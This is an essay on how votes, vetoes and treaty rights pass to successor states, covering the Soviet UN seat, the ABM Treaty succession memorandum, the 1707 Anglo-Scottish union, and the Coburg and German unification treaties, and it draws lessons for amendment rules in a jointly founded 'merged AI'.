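Joris van de Riet replied in *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council* that courts and governments had long treated Russia as the same state as the Soviet Union. The International Court of Justice said so in 2008 and again in March 2022, in a case Ukraine brought under the Genocide Convention. Russia had never ratified that convention under its own name, so if it did not continue the Soviet Union's legal personality, it was not a party and Ukraine could not sue it under the convention.

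Another difficulty with Grant's proposed replacement, Ukraine, is that it had been a UN member separate from the Soviet Union since 1945. Van de Riet saw no reason why a state that had always been distinct from the Soviet Union should now be its heir. Ukraine's government has not claimed the seat. *No, Russia cannot be removed from the UN Security Council*, an earlier article by van de Riet on the Leiden Law Blog, relies on practice. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all permanent members, but the Council had long passed resolutions even when one of them abstained. In 1971 the Court upheld this practice because members had consistently accepted it. Van de Riet argued that thirty years of accepting Russia had the same effect on Article 23.

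Neither lawyer thinks the seat passed automatically. Van de Riet agrees that members made a choice in 1991, and calls it the only reasonable one. He has the stronger argument about what the law now is, but that argument rests on members' practice. If their acceptance overrode the text, then Russia holds the seat because they accept it, and a broad and lasting refusal might one day count as practice too. Nine votes at one meeting would be much weaker evidence of practice than thirty years of agreement. The other four permanent members would also see that nine votes could remove them, which may be why Russia still has its seat four years later.

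### Why Yugoslavia's claim failed

Other members have broken up, and the UN has not always let one of the pieces keep the old place.

| What happened | Who claimed the old place | How the UN responded |
|---|---|---|
| Partition of India, 1947 | India | India kept it, over some members' objections, and Pakistan applied as a new state |
| End of the Soviet Union, 1991 | Russia | No member objected |
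| Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1992 | Serbia and Montenegro, as one state | The Security Council and the Assembly refused, and told it to apply |
| Division of Czechoslovakia, 1993 | Neither new state, though they had agreed to share out its posts | UN bodies refused to divide the posts, and the Assembly admitted both as new members |
| Separation of Serbia and Montenegro, 2006 | Serbia | Serbia kept it, and Montenegro applied |

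Size explains some of this. Russia had about half of the Soviet Union's people and three-quarters of its land, while Serbia and Montenegro together had less than half of Yugoslavia's people and less than half of its land. The attitude of the other successor states seems to have mattered at least as much. The Soviet republics had backed Russia in writing, whereas the other former Yugoslav republics disputed Belgrade's claim, and some were at war with forces it supported. When Serbia did keep the UN membership in 2006, its joint constitution with Montenegro had already provided that whichever republic left would not inherit it. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of consent.

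Yugoslavia also shows that a name can stay in use after the authority attached to it has ended. The Security Council found in Resolution 777 that the old federation had ceased to exist, and the General Assembly barred the new federation from taking part in its work, but the old nameplate and flag stayed in place. In *Correspondents' Agora*, an exchange of letters among lawyers that followed an article by Blum, one lawyer objected that the flag was "the symbol of a nonexistent state". The new federation did not join as a new member until 2000.

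In each of these cases, the other members decided who inherited the authority attached to a name. If a merged AI's founders identify themselves only by name, they leave the same decision to whoever remains. At the UN, a claimant had to satisfy, or at least avoid provoking, well over a hundred governments, but a merged AI might have only two founders. If the United States and China shared one and either broke up, the other alone would choose its new partner. It could pick the fragment most likely to vote its way, or recognise none and argue that its former partner's right to amend the AI had lapsed.

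An AI also needs a definition of recognition. UN staff could replace the Soviet nameplate with Russia's over the holidays without deciding whether Russia was a successor. Software that checked each amendment against a fixed list of founders would still have required the Soviet Union's signature. Software that followed recognition would need rules for whose recognition counted and what to do if the surviving founders disagreed. The drafters could borrow from Alma-Ata and give the heirs of a founder that breaks up a year to name one of themselves to hold its vote. The other founders would have to accept their choice. This would stop a surviving founder from choosing its own partner, but it wouldn't help if the heirs were at war.

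### The members who came later

Most of the UN's members had no part in writing the Charter. According to *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026), more than 140 of the 193 were not among the 51 founders (the 50 that signed in San Francisco, and Poland, which signed later). Many were still colonies in 1945. Unlike a person born under a constitution, each later member expressly accepted the Charter when it joined. But it had to accept the Charter as it stood or stay out of the one organisation nearly every other state belonged to, so its acceptance doesn't show that it approved of the veto.

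Smaller states had objected to the veto in San Francisco too. They signed partly because the great powers promised them a chance to reconsider. John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that the Charter had won acceptance only with a provision assuring "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience". Article 109 let two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council (nine since 1968) call a conference to review the whole Charter, and no permanent member could veto the call. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would go on the agenda automatically and would need only a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members.

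This resembles the question that some American states put to their voters every ten or twenty years, except that the Charter required it only once. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed the next month, despite a Soviet vote against. The Assembly set up a committee to choose the time and place. *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Ponzio, 2026) recounts how the committee kept reporting that the time had not yet come. It last met in September 1967, although the Assembly then voted to keep it in existence. The conference was never held, like the one that Iowa's voters approved in the 1920s.

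The idea has recently gained supporters. Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in November 2024, and the Article 109 Coalition, a group of campaigning organisations, launched in 2025. In July 2026, Haner listed Kazakhstan, The Gambia and Romania among the governments that had since backed the use of Article 109. In September, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. The coalition's director, Heba Aly, says in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that a conference is "very much within reach" because no permanent member can veto it. A conference would still need 129 votes in the Assembly and nine in the Council, and far fewer than 129 governments have publicly asked for one.

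Meanwhile, the most powerful permanent members of the Security Council have been meeting by themselves. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration on peace, which commentators compared to the Yalta conference of 1945. Ryan argued in *After Shenzhen, the Wider UN Membership Must Shape Reform* (2026) that the other UN members should have a say in what comes next.

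### What a conference could change

Each state would have one vote at a review conference, but any change to the Charter that the conference recommended would still need ratification by all five permanent members. Any one of them could therefore block a change to the veto, which most members wanted to discuss.

Ryan's best evidence that this need not be fatal comes from 1963, when the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but within two years all five permanent members had ratified the change. Ryan thinks the arrival of so many newly independent states led them to reconsider. He also notes that the example is limited, because the five gave up none of their own power and only added seats that carried no veto.

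UN members have changed more by reinterpreting the Charter than by amending it. *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* (Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman, 2024) describes a common pattern. A crisis exposes a gap, some states propose a new reading of the text, others contest it, and if most eventually accept it, repeated use makes it normal. In 1950 the General Assembly decided that it could take up threats to peace when a veto had blocked the Security Council. Since 2022 it has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it. Later members have gained a real voice this way, though they have used it to embarrass states that cast vetoes and have never overruled a veto.

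### A new body with the old one's name

The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) proposes founding a second organisation, also called the United Nations, because nobody can lawfully amend the present Charter without the consent of all five permanent members. The new charter would take effect once a majority of current members, now 97 states, had ratified it. The new body would inherit the old one's assets, debts, treaties and resolutions. Every present member would automatically belong to it, and the 1945 Charter would end six months later.

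Under the new charter, no single state could block an amendment. If ten years passed without a review conference, one would have to meet within the next five years, with no vote on whether to hold it. The 1955 conference never took place, and this rule would prevent that from happening again. It would also give each later generation of members a chance to revise the rules.

Augusto Lopez-Claros and Andrew Strauss, who helped produce the draft, defend the method in Democracy Without Borders' *How to circumvent the veto and establish a Second UN Charter*. Their main precedent is the US Constitution. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, so the convention of 1787 wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine had ratified it. They also cite how the UN replaced the League of Nations and how the World Trade Organization replaced an earlier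 trade agreement.

These precedents are weaker than they look, because the old body didn't survive to dispute its successor's claims. All thirteen American states had joined the new union by 1790, and the League's own assembly voted in 1946 to dissolve it and hand over its property. The permanent members might reject a replacement charter. A treaty can't ordinarily take rights away from states that haven't accepted it, so the five could keep meeting under the 1945 Charter, leaving two organisations called the United Nations. Banks, courts and governments, including the United States, which hosts the headquarters, would have to decide which one owned the accounts and the archives. Lopez-Claros and Strauss concede that the politics would be harder than the law, and that some powers might not join.

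People shut out of a merged AI's amendment rules could try something similar by building a second AI with fairer rules and declaring it the successor to the first. The plan has some chance at the UN because its members supply its money and troops and could send both to the new body instead. Founders who had already given a merged AI everything they owned would have nothing left to give the second one.

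## The ABM Treaty, where one party became four

Russia alone took over the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council, but several former republics wanted a share in its arms agreements with the United States. One of these was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each country's defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The treaty had only two parties, so when one ceased to exist, lawyers could reasonably question whether there was still a treaty. Diplomats spent about four years working on an agreement to replace the Soviet Union with four states, but it never took effect.

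### A treaty between two parties

Both governments expected that if one side built widespread defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore allowed each party two defensive sites, which a protocol cut to one in 1974. A site could have up to 100 interceptor missiles, and each party could keep 15 more launchers at its test ranges. Neither party could transfer its systems to another state or deploy them abroad. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a party's territory and face outwards, which made them less useful for directing interceptors.

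Either party could propose an amendment, but it took effect only if both agreed and ratified it. The treaty had no end date. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. No article dealt with a party that ceased to exist.

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia inherited most of its missile defences, including the one working site, around Moscow. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* lists the facilities in other former Soviet republics: two early-warning radars in Ukraine, one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, the interceptor test range in Kazakhstan, and another radar that Russia had started building in Belarus. If Russia alone had replaced the Soviet Union as a party to the treaty, all of these would have been on foreign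 soil, contrary to its terms.

Russia therefore had a reason to want other republics in the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine wanted to join because they saw membership of arms treaties as part of being independent. The Defense Department reportedly wanted as few new parties as possible, in case the United States later sought amendments. The State Department thought the republics should decide whether to join, and the White House agreed. Only Russia and those three republics took part in the talks, which began in late 1993, so the final agreement named those four.

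### Shared missiles and separate votes

The United States and the four republics signed the nine-article *Memorandum of Understanding* on succession in New York on 26 September 1997.

| Article | What it provided |
|---|---|
| I | The United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine would be the parties to the treaty |
| II | The four successors would assume the Soviet Union's rights and obligations |
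| III | Each would carry out the treaty on its own territory and in its own activities |
| IV | "USSR" would mean the four successors, their combined land would count as the national territory, and the capital would still be Moscow |
| V | They could keep using facilities in states outside the treaty, such as Latvia, if those states consented |
| VI | Together they could have one deployment area and 15 test launchers |
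| VII | They could transfer systems to one another |
| VIII | All parties would have equal legal status in the Standing Consultative Commission, the body that discussed how to apply the treaty |
| IX | The memorandum would take effect once all five states had ratified or approved it |

Articles IV, VI and VII treat the four successors as if they were still one country, but Articles I and VIII treat them separately. No article explains how they would consent to an amendment. The more natural reading is that each could refuse, because Article I made each of them a party and the 1972 treaty required the parties' agreement for amendments. A lawyer could still argue from Article IV that the four together stood in for the Soviet Union and so had to consent or refuse as one.

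The *Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1997), which the five states signed on the same day, support that reading. Agreements negotiated in the commission would take effect only when all five parties had approved them. To keep an absent party from delaying the others, the regulations counted a party as approving if it didn't object within 30 days of receiving the text. Silence would not have been enough to amend the treaty, because each party also had to ratify any amendment.

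The memorandum shows why a founder's weight in a merged AI's goals is easier to pass on than the founder's vote. The four successors could share 100 interceptors in any proportion without changing the total. If the charity in the river agreement broke into four, its one-third weight could likewise be split into four twelfths. A veto can't be split this way, so the four new charities would either share one veto, and need a rule for using it, or each hold a whole one.

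### Whether the Senate had to agree

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty. The Clinton administration argued that it didn't need this consent to name the Soviet Union's successors. Walter Dellinger set out the legal case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Legislative Provision Regarding ABM Treaty* (1996). He reasoned that the president's exclusive power to recognise new states includes deciding which of a dissolved state's treaties bind them, and that the president also interprets and carries out treaties. On this view, the memorandum naming the successors only implemented a treaty the Senate had already approved.

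Spring and Moore (1997), in *The Senate's Right to Approve ABM Treaty Changes Must Be Upheld*, replied that the memorandum changed the treaty's substance. The United States would need four states instead of one to agree to any amendment, and three of the new parties would have no right to a site. The other eleven former republics would be free to build as many sites as they liked. The last complaint is weak, because a treaty with Russia alone would have left fourteen republics free. The complaint about consent is stronger, because the list of states that must agree to an amendment is as much a part of the bargain as the number of launchers.

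In *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), Senator Carl Levin warned that the critics' principle would cast doubt on many other agreements. In 1995 the United States had listed 35 Soviet treaties that would continue with Ukraine, on subjects from taxation to incidents at sea, and the Senate had not voted on Ukraine's succession to any of them. The Senate did review the protocol that brought Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine into the START I treaty on long-range weapons, but not the similar arrangements for two other arms treaties.

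The Senate won this dispute by political means. In May 1997 it approved an unrelated agreement on conventional forces on the condition that the president submit the memorandum. The administration didn't have the votes to defeat the condition and accepted it. According to the Congressional Research Service, many who insisted on a vote wanted to get rid of the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a national missile defence. Some senators who supported the treaty also wanted a vote, to protect the Senate's powers.

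### Whether there was still a treaty

Other critics, such as Rivkin and Casey (2000) in *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*, argued that the treaty lapsed on 25 December 1991. In their view, no state continued the Soviet Union's legal personality, because Russia had lost too much territory to be the same state, and no successor could perform everything the Soviet Union had promised. They argued that a two-party treaty ends automatically in that case, and that a successor can claim it only with the other party's consent, which for the United States had to include the Senate's.

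They also quoted a November 1997 letter in which President Clinton conceded that neither recognising Russia as the only successor nor simply recognising all the new states would have fully preserved the original treaty. This weakens the administration's claim that it was merely implementing an existing treaty, since somebody had to negotiate new terms. But it doesn't show that the treaty had lapsed, because parties often have to adjust agreements that are still in force. Rivkin and Casey also had to deny that Russia continued the Soviet Union, although the United States had not objected when Russia claimed this at the United Nations.

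Dellinger had argued that the treaty would remain in force between the United States and Russia even if nobody else joined. Five years later, under President George W. Bush, two lawyers in the same office were less sure. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001) said that one could argue "with considerable force" that the treaty had not survived, and that people still disputed who its parties were almost ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

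### What international law provides

The 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties sets different rules depending on how a state ends.

| Event | General rule |
|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | It starts with a clean slate. It may join most multilateral treaties by giving notice, but it keeps a two-party treaty only if the other party agrees |
| Part of a state separates, or the whole state breaks up | Treaties that covered the whole territory continue for each successor |
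| States unite | Their treaties continue, normally only for the territory they covered before |

The clean-slate rule is the closest of the three to Jefferson's view that no generation can bind the next. The argument for it is that colonies had no part in the treaties their rulers made for them. The convention doesn't give the same freedom to states that separate from a country they belonged to.

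Read literally, the continuity rule would have made all twelve republics parties to the ABM Treaty. (The United States had never recognised the three Baltic states as part of the Soviet Union.) Each could have claimed a site with 100 interceptors, for a total of 1,200 on territory where the treaty had allowed 100. The convention makes an exception where continuing a treaty would defeat its purpose or radically change how it operates. But it doesn't set limits for the successors to share, so they and the United States had to negotiate them.

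Only 23 states are parties to the convention, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, and eleven of them were once part of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia. Of the five states that signed the ABM memorandum, only Ukraine is a party. The convention came into force in November 1996, nearly five years after the Soviet Union ended. American officials nevertheless started from its continuity rule when they reviewed old Soviet treaties with Ukraine. The rules bind most states only if they are also customary law, meaning practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

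In a dispute about the Danube, judges had to consider whether a treaty survives when one party dissolves. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks that would generate hydroelectricity, as Köböl-Benda describes in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment 25 Years On*. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of 1992, and Hungary argued, among other things, that the treaty had ended when its partner disappeared. Slovakia replied that the treaty had passed to it.

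In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice avoided deciding whether the continuity rule was customary law. It relied instead on Article 12 of the convention, under which a change of states does not affect rights and obligations that attach to territory. The court held that this rule was customary and covered the 1977 treaty, which therefore bound Slovakia. Both sides had broken the treaty and events had overtaken parts of it, so the court told them to negotiate a solution.

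Hungary still had only one partner after Czechoslovakia split in two. Czechoslovakia's part of the project lay in Slovakia, and Hungary and Slovakia both accepted Slovakia as the only successor to Czechoslovakia's rights and duties in the project. If two states had founded the river AI and one of them broke up, the same reasoning might give its vote to whichever successor contained that state's stretch of the river. This reasoning would be much harder to apply to an AI that ran in data centres on several continents and affected people everywhere. The rule also covers only states, so it would not help the water company or the charity.

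### How vetoes multiply

When every party must agree to an amendment, Russia can block it alone. The vetoes of the three smaller successors therefore matter only when Russia would accept an amendment and at least one of them would not. Some opponents of the ABM memorandum feared that the three would side with Russia and outvote the United States by four to one, but under a unanimity rule that would be no worse than a refusal by Russia alone.

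Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed amendment and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of parties.

| Who must agree | Chance that the amendment passes |
|---|---|
| The United States and one partner | 0.9² = 81% |
| The United States and all four successors | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| The United States and all twelve republics | 0.9¹³ = 25% |
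| The United States and at least three of the four successors | 0.9 × 0.948 = 85% |

In the last row the successors hold one collective vote, and three of the four can cast it in favour. The chance that at least three accept is 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 94.8%, so the group would be easier to persuade than a single partner. But if each state's chance of accepting is below about 77%, the group is harder to persuade than a single partner. A collective vote also doesn't help if all four must agree before casting it, because the chance is then 59% again.

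Real governments don't decide independently. If the three smaller states always copied Russia, an amendment's chance of passing would stay at 81%. If instead no two parties objected to the same amendment, each would block a different tenth of all proposals, and only half would pass. Governments can also bargain by rewriting a proposal to suit a reluctant party or paying for its consent, and they may not propose amendments that are certain to fail.

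The parties may also differ in how willing they are to accept an amendment. Levin told the Senate that Russia had been the hardest partner in the commission's talks and that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had been more open to American proposals. Suppose the United States accepts 90% of the time, Russia 50% and the other three 95% each. An amendment passes 45% of the time if Russia is the only successor with a veto, and 39% of the time if all four have one. The extra vetoes lower the chance of passage, but by far less than in the example with equal chances.

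John Holum, who ran the US arms control agency, likewise testified that the three states had not complicated the talks. His testimony is useful evidence only about the mid-1990s. Russia and Ukraine have since gone to war, and Ukraine would now have reasons to refuse an amendment that Moscow wanted.

The rules for a merged AI could give each founder's successors a single shared vote, decided by a majority of them, with a tie-break. Without such a rule, a founder that liked the existing goals could split itself into four companies and make any change harder. If changes needed a set share of the votes, such as two-thirds, it could also gain power by splitting.

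### Notice to four governments

Ukraine's parliament approved the ABM memorandum in January 2001 by 294 votes to 1, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU* reported. By that November all four successors had ratified it, though Russia had attached a condition that the United States seemed unlikely to meet. The US president never submitted it to the Senate, and because all five states had to ratify it, the United States could stop it by doing nothing. The successors' admission was therefore subject to the same kind of veto that they would hold once admitted.

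SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence* reports that the US government treated Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, while all five states took part in the Standing Consultative Commission. The states could therefore keep discussing the treaty without settling which of them were parties to it, but an amendment would have forced them to decide whose ratification counted.

The United States ended the treaty before that happened. The treaty required a withdrawing party to notify "the other Party", in the singular. On 13 December 2001 American diplomats gave notice to Russia at 4:30 a.m., Washington time, and to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus at 9, as Kellerhals reported in *U.S. Will Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The notes, which appear in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), all had the same text. In them the United States acknowledged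 that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 but didn't identify its successor, which was unnecessary because every likely candidate had received a note.

Levin had relied on this right to leave when he played down the danger of extra vetoes. He pointed out that the United States could withdraw if a treaty partner blocked a change that the United States badly needed. The smaller successors could not have kept the treaty in force by themselves. *History of Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements* (Ivanova, 2026) recounts that when the United States and Russia abandoned a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, Belarus said it would keep observing it. This did not limit American or Russian missiles. If the founders of a merged AI can't withdraw from it, a veto held by even the smallest successor could bind them for as long as the AI runs.

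## Merged states whose founders ceased to exist

When two states merge, carrying out their agreement immediately ends at least one of them, whereas the Soviet Union broke up for reasons that had little to do with the ABM Treaty. After a merger, nobody who signed for the vanished state can complain about a breach or consent to a change. The AIs in Dai's proposal would face the same problem once they had given everything to their successor. The 1978 convention's rule for uniting states doesn't help, because it covers only their treaties with other countries.

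The German lawyer Jochen Frowein examined agreements of this kind in *Der Eingliederungsvertrag im Völkerrecht und im Staatsrecht* (1970). He doubted the view of some lawyers that such a treaty ends automatically when its parties merge, but he also saw that a surviving treaty may offer little protection. Its terms usually become part of the merged state's law, and the legislature can repeal them like any other law. Promises to the weaker side are safe only if some higher law binds the legislature.

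### A parliament with 45 Scottish members

On 1 May 1707 England and Scotland became one kingdom. The *Union with Scotland Act* gave it "one and the same Parliament", and both old parliaments ended. Commissioners for each kingdom had drawn up the agreement, and each parliament had then ratified it. The Law Society of Scotland's *The union and the law* says that neither parliament took part in negotiating the terms, but argues that the agreement was still a treaty in international law.

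Some terms were harder to change than others, at least on paper. The new parliament could make the same laws on taxation and government for the whole country, but it could change Scottish private law only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland. Scotland's highest civil court was to remain "in all time coming". A separate act, which became part of the agreement, secured Scotland's Presbyterian church forever as a fundamental condition of the union. But the drafters didn't name anyone to judge whether a change was useful to the Scots, or to stop a forbidden change.

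That left the new parliament to decide. Scotland had 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, and 16 of its peers sat in the House of Lords. If everyone in the Commons voted and all 45 Scots opposed a bill to change the terms, it would still pass with the support of 280 of the 513 English and Welsh members, or about 55%. Without any Scottish members, it would have needed 257, or just over 50%, so Scotland's seats raised the share required by less than five percentage points.

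The Church Patronage (Scotland) Act 1711 gave landowners back the right to choose parish ministers, which the Scottish Parliament had abolished in 1690. Many Scots thought this broke the promise to leave their church alone. The church protested for decades, the dispute helped to split it in 1843, and Parliament did not repeal the act until 1874. In 1713, after a quarrel over a tax on malt, Scottish peers tried to dissolve the union. The House of Lords defeated their motion by four votes, so an ordinary majority came close to ending an agreement that was supposed to last forever.

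The 1707 terms also required university professors to accept the church's confession of faith, and many Scots were glad when Parliament dropped this rule for most professors in 1853. If Parliament had never changed the permanent terms, Scotland would have kept its ministers' independence from landowners, but also the religious test for professors.

### What the courts made of "forever"

In 1953 two Scottish nationalists, John MacCormick and Ian Hamilton, challenged the title Elizabeth II in court because Scotland had never had an Elizabeth I. The court ruled against them, holding that they had no right to sue and that the treaty of union didn't cover the numbering of monarchs. But Lord Cooper, Scotland's most senior judge, questioned unlimited parliamentary sovereignty, calling it "a distinctively English principle" (quoted in Political News from Scotland, 2013). The union had replaced both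 parliaments with a new one, and he couldn't see why the new one should inherit everything from the English Parliament and nothing from the Scottish one. The government's lawyer had conceded that Parliament "could not" alter certain fundamental conditions of the union (Legal Issues in Scotland Wiki).

A leading textbook of the time replied that the English Parliament could not have meant to give up the sovereignty it already had. Frowein found this unconvincing, and the reply does seem to assume what it needs to prove, because the English Parliament ended too and its intentions can't settle what the Scots had agreed to. But Lord Cooper's argument has a practical weakness, because he saw little point in asking what Parliament could do without asking who could stop it, and his own court could not. Taylor (2025) explains in *A British Common Law Public Law after the 1707 Union* that the judges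 held they had no competence to decide whether the government's acts complied with the treaty.

The UK Supreme Court faced a similar argument in 2023, about the union of Great Britain and Ireland. According to its judgment, the British and Irish parliaments had each passed an act in 1800 with an identical Article VI, which put people in both countries on the same footing in trade. After Brexit, the Northern Ireland Protocol kept Northern Ireland under many European Union rules, which meant checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. Jim Allister, a unionist politician, and others argued that this broke Article VI.

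They lost because Parliament, in a 2018 act, had given the protocol priority over other domestic law, a point that Public Law for Everyone's *Nothing to see here?* (2023) discusses. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Northern Ireland Office*, the court didn't specifically decide whether the protocol conflicted with Article VI. It didn't need to, because Parliament could override the old terms either way.

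An article from the DCU Brexit Institute (2023) discussed what this meant for the union of 1707. The judgment doesn't settle the question, because Lord Cooper had relied on Scottish constitutional law. Still, a court that allowed Parliament to override the terms of 1800 would need a good reason to protect those of 1707. Some judges have suggested that Parliament must use clear words to repeal a constitutional statute. This rule would protect the weaker side from careless changes but not from deliberate ones.

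There is also a case for letting Parliament decide. The Irish Parliament that agreed to the union was entirely Protestant, though most people in Ireland were Catholic. The acts of 1800 provided that the Church of Ireland and the Church of England would be united forever. In 1869 Parliament ended the Irish church's official status, with the support of most Irish members. A court that enforced the original terms would have protected a bargain made by an Irish Parliament that no longer existed, against the wishes of most people in Ireland.

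### Two towns sue for a state that no longer exists

Coburg was a small duchy in central Germany that became a republic after the First World War. *Coburg wird bayerisch* (Kleiser, 2020) records that in November 1919 its voters rejected joining the new state of Thuringia by 26,102 to 3,466. They didn't vote on the terms of the merger with Bavaria, which the two governments signed eleven weeks later. The *Staatsvertrag zwischen den Freistaaten Bayern und Coburg* (Stadt Coburg, 1920) transferred Coburg's sovereignty to Bavaria, which in return made promises about matters such as the status of three towns. A national law of April 1920 carried out the merger, and on 1 July Coburg ceased to be a state.

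When people in Coburg later thought Bavaria had broken its promises, it was unclear who could sue. West Germany's Constitutional Court could hear disputes between states, but Coburg was no longer one. The court had already faced this problem in the 1950s with Lippe, a state that had become part of North Rhine-Westphalia. It treated Lippe as still existing, but only for disputes about the terms of its merger. The highest local authorities in Lippe's old territory could speak for it because they represented the people who lived there. Frowein defended this fiction, arguing that someone had to be able to hold the larger state to its promises.

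In the first Coburg case, decided in 1967, the towns of Coburg and Neustadt sued, but the surrounding rural district refused to join them. The court let the towns proceed, reasoning that one of several possible claimants should not be able to block the case by staying out for irrelevant or mistaken reasons. It then tested a Bavarian law against the treaty of 1920, even though the Nazis had since abolished the German states' independence and the Allies had set up new states after 1945.

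Federal law ranks above Bavarian law, so the towns had a remedy that the Scots lacked. Bavaria's parliament could not override the treaty by passing an act, as the British Parliament can. In 1816 the Swiss confederation had similarly guaranteed the treaties that joined the former lands of the Bishop of Basel to Bern and Basel. If two companies merged their AIs, a national court might be able to enforce the terms. Two great powers have no court above them, so they would have to create a body that could enforce the terms against the merged AI before giving it control of everything they owned.

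### When a court rewrites the promise

In a second Coburg case, in January 1973, the Constitutional Court set out a test for when the larger state no longer has to keep its promise. Bleckmann (1974) summarises the test in *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1973*. Circumstances must have changed fundamentally since the states signed the treaty, and the change must make it unreasonable to hold the larger state to its promise. The court must also weigh the interests of the people the promise was meant to benefit, which may have become more or less important over time.

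If a promise fails this test, the court first tries to adapt it, for instance by making the duty lighter. If that isn't possible, the larger state may instead have to pay enough money to keep the balance between what each side gave and received.

Suppose the river charity had merged into the city government in return for a promise of cold water for the salmon, and the salmon had then left for good. A court using the German test might order the city to release less water, or to release it for another fish. If neither made sense, the city could pay for conservation on a different river. It could not keep the water and owe nothing.

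This is a power to amend that neither founder had agreed to give a judge. The local authorities can argue against a change, but they can't veto it. In 1965 an administrative court in Münster went further. It held that circumstances had changed so completely since 1918 that an agreement from that year merging two municipalities no longer mattered.

The Constitutional Court also limited what counts as a permanent promise. The treaty of 1920 had assured Coburg that a Bavarian forestry office would move to the town of Königsberg. In a third case, in 1974, both sides accepted that this guaranteed the office's existence, but the court disagreed. *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1975* (1977) reports that the court required Bavaria to keep the office only until a justified reorganisation affected all its forestry offices alike. The court reasoned that states must be able to reform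 their administration, so anyone who wants a permanent guarantee must write it clearly and expressly.

That rule is sensible for forestry offices, but it can be hard on a founder that no longer exists. Coburg's negotiators could not have known in 1920 how explicit a court would want them to be 54 years later, and nobody could add the missing words afterward. If a merged AI interpreted its founders' agreement this way, a founder would lose any protection it had thought too obvious to spell out.

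### Five heirs to East Germany

The treaty between East and West Germany provided for East Germany's disappearance. Politicians had debated whether to unite under a new constitution or have the east join the existing West German one, as Rossi describes in *Wiedervereinigung und deutsche Verfassung*. They chose the second, and East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October 1990. Article 44 of the *Einigungsvertrag*, or Unification Treaty, allows each of the eastern states named in Article 1 to assert, after that date, rights that the treaty gave to East Germany or to those states.

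A state can therefore go to court without the others' agreement. No judge has to invent a fiction or decide who represents the people of the east, and the western side doesn't get to pick its opponent. German law already had small precedents for this. Since 1955 the state of Baden-Württemberg had required a municipality that gave up its independence to provide in the merger agreement for someone to represent it, for a limited time, in later disputes. Frowein thought this a model for others. A similar rule applied to merged companies.

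The heirs had no part in writing the treaty. East Germany had abolished its states in 1952 and was still restoring Brandenburg, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia when the treaty was written. These states elected their first parliaments eleven days after unification. Until they had governments, commissioners appointed by the East German government ran them, according to the *Sozialistische Verfassung DDR Kommentar* (1997). A treaty can evidently name an heir that doesn't exist yet. But these heirs represent territories, so the many East Germans who moved west after 1990 have no state to assert the treaty for them.

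The effect of Article 44 is hard to judge. The eastern states can already sue the federal government in the Constitutional Court over their own rights, so they need the article mainly when the treaty gave a right to East Germany as a whole. No claim of that kind has become as well known as the Coburg cases.

The treaty protected one of its most disputed terms differently, by adding a clause to the constitution. The term barred the reversal of certain expropriations in the east. Former owners challenged this, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1991. East Germany had been gone for six months by then, but its successor states didn't have to defend the term, because it was now part of united Germany's constitution.

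The eastern states are also much better placed than Scotland was to block a change to such a term. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the lower house and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote. The Bundesrat has 69 votes, so an amendment needs 46. The five eastern states have 19, and if all five opposed an amendment, it would need 46 of the other 50 votes. If Berlin joined them with its four votes, every other state would have to support the amendment. But most of the treaty became ordinary federal law, which the federal parliament can change much more easily.

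### A right to enforce is not a right to amend

In each union somebody can change the old terms, but it is rarely the same body that can enforce them.

| Union | Who can enforce the old terms | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| England and Scotland, 1707 | No court has claimed the power to enforce them against Parliament | Parliament, by an ordinary majority |
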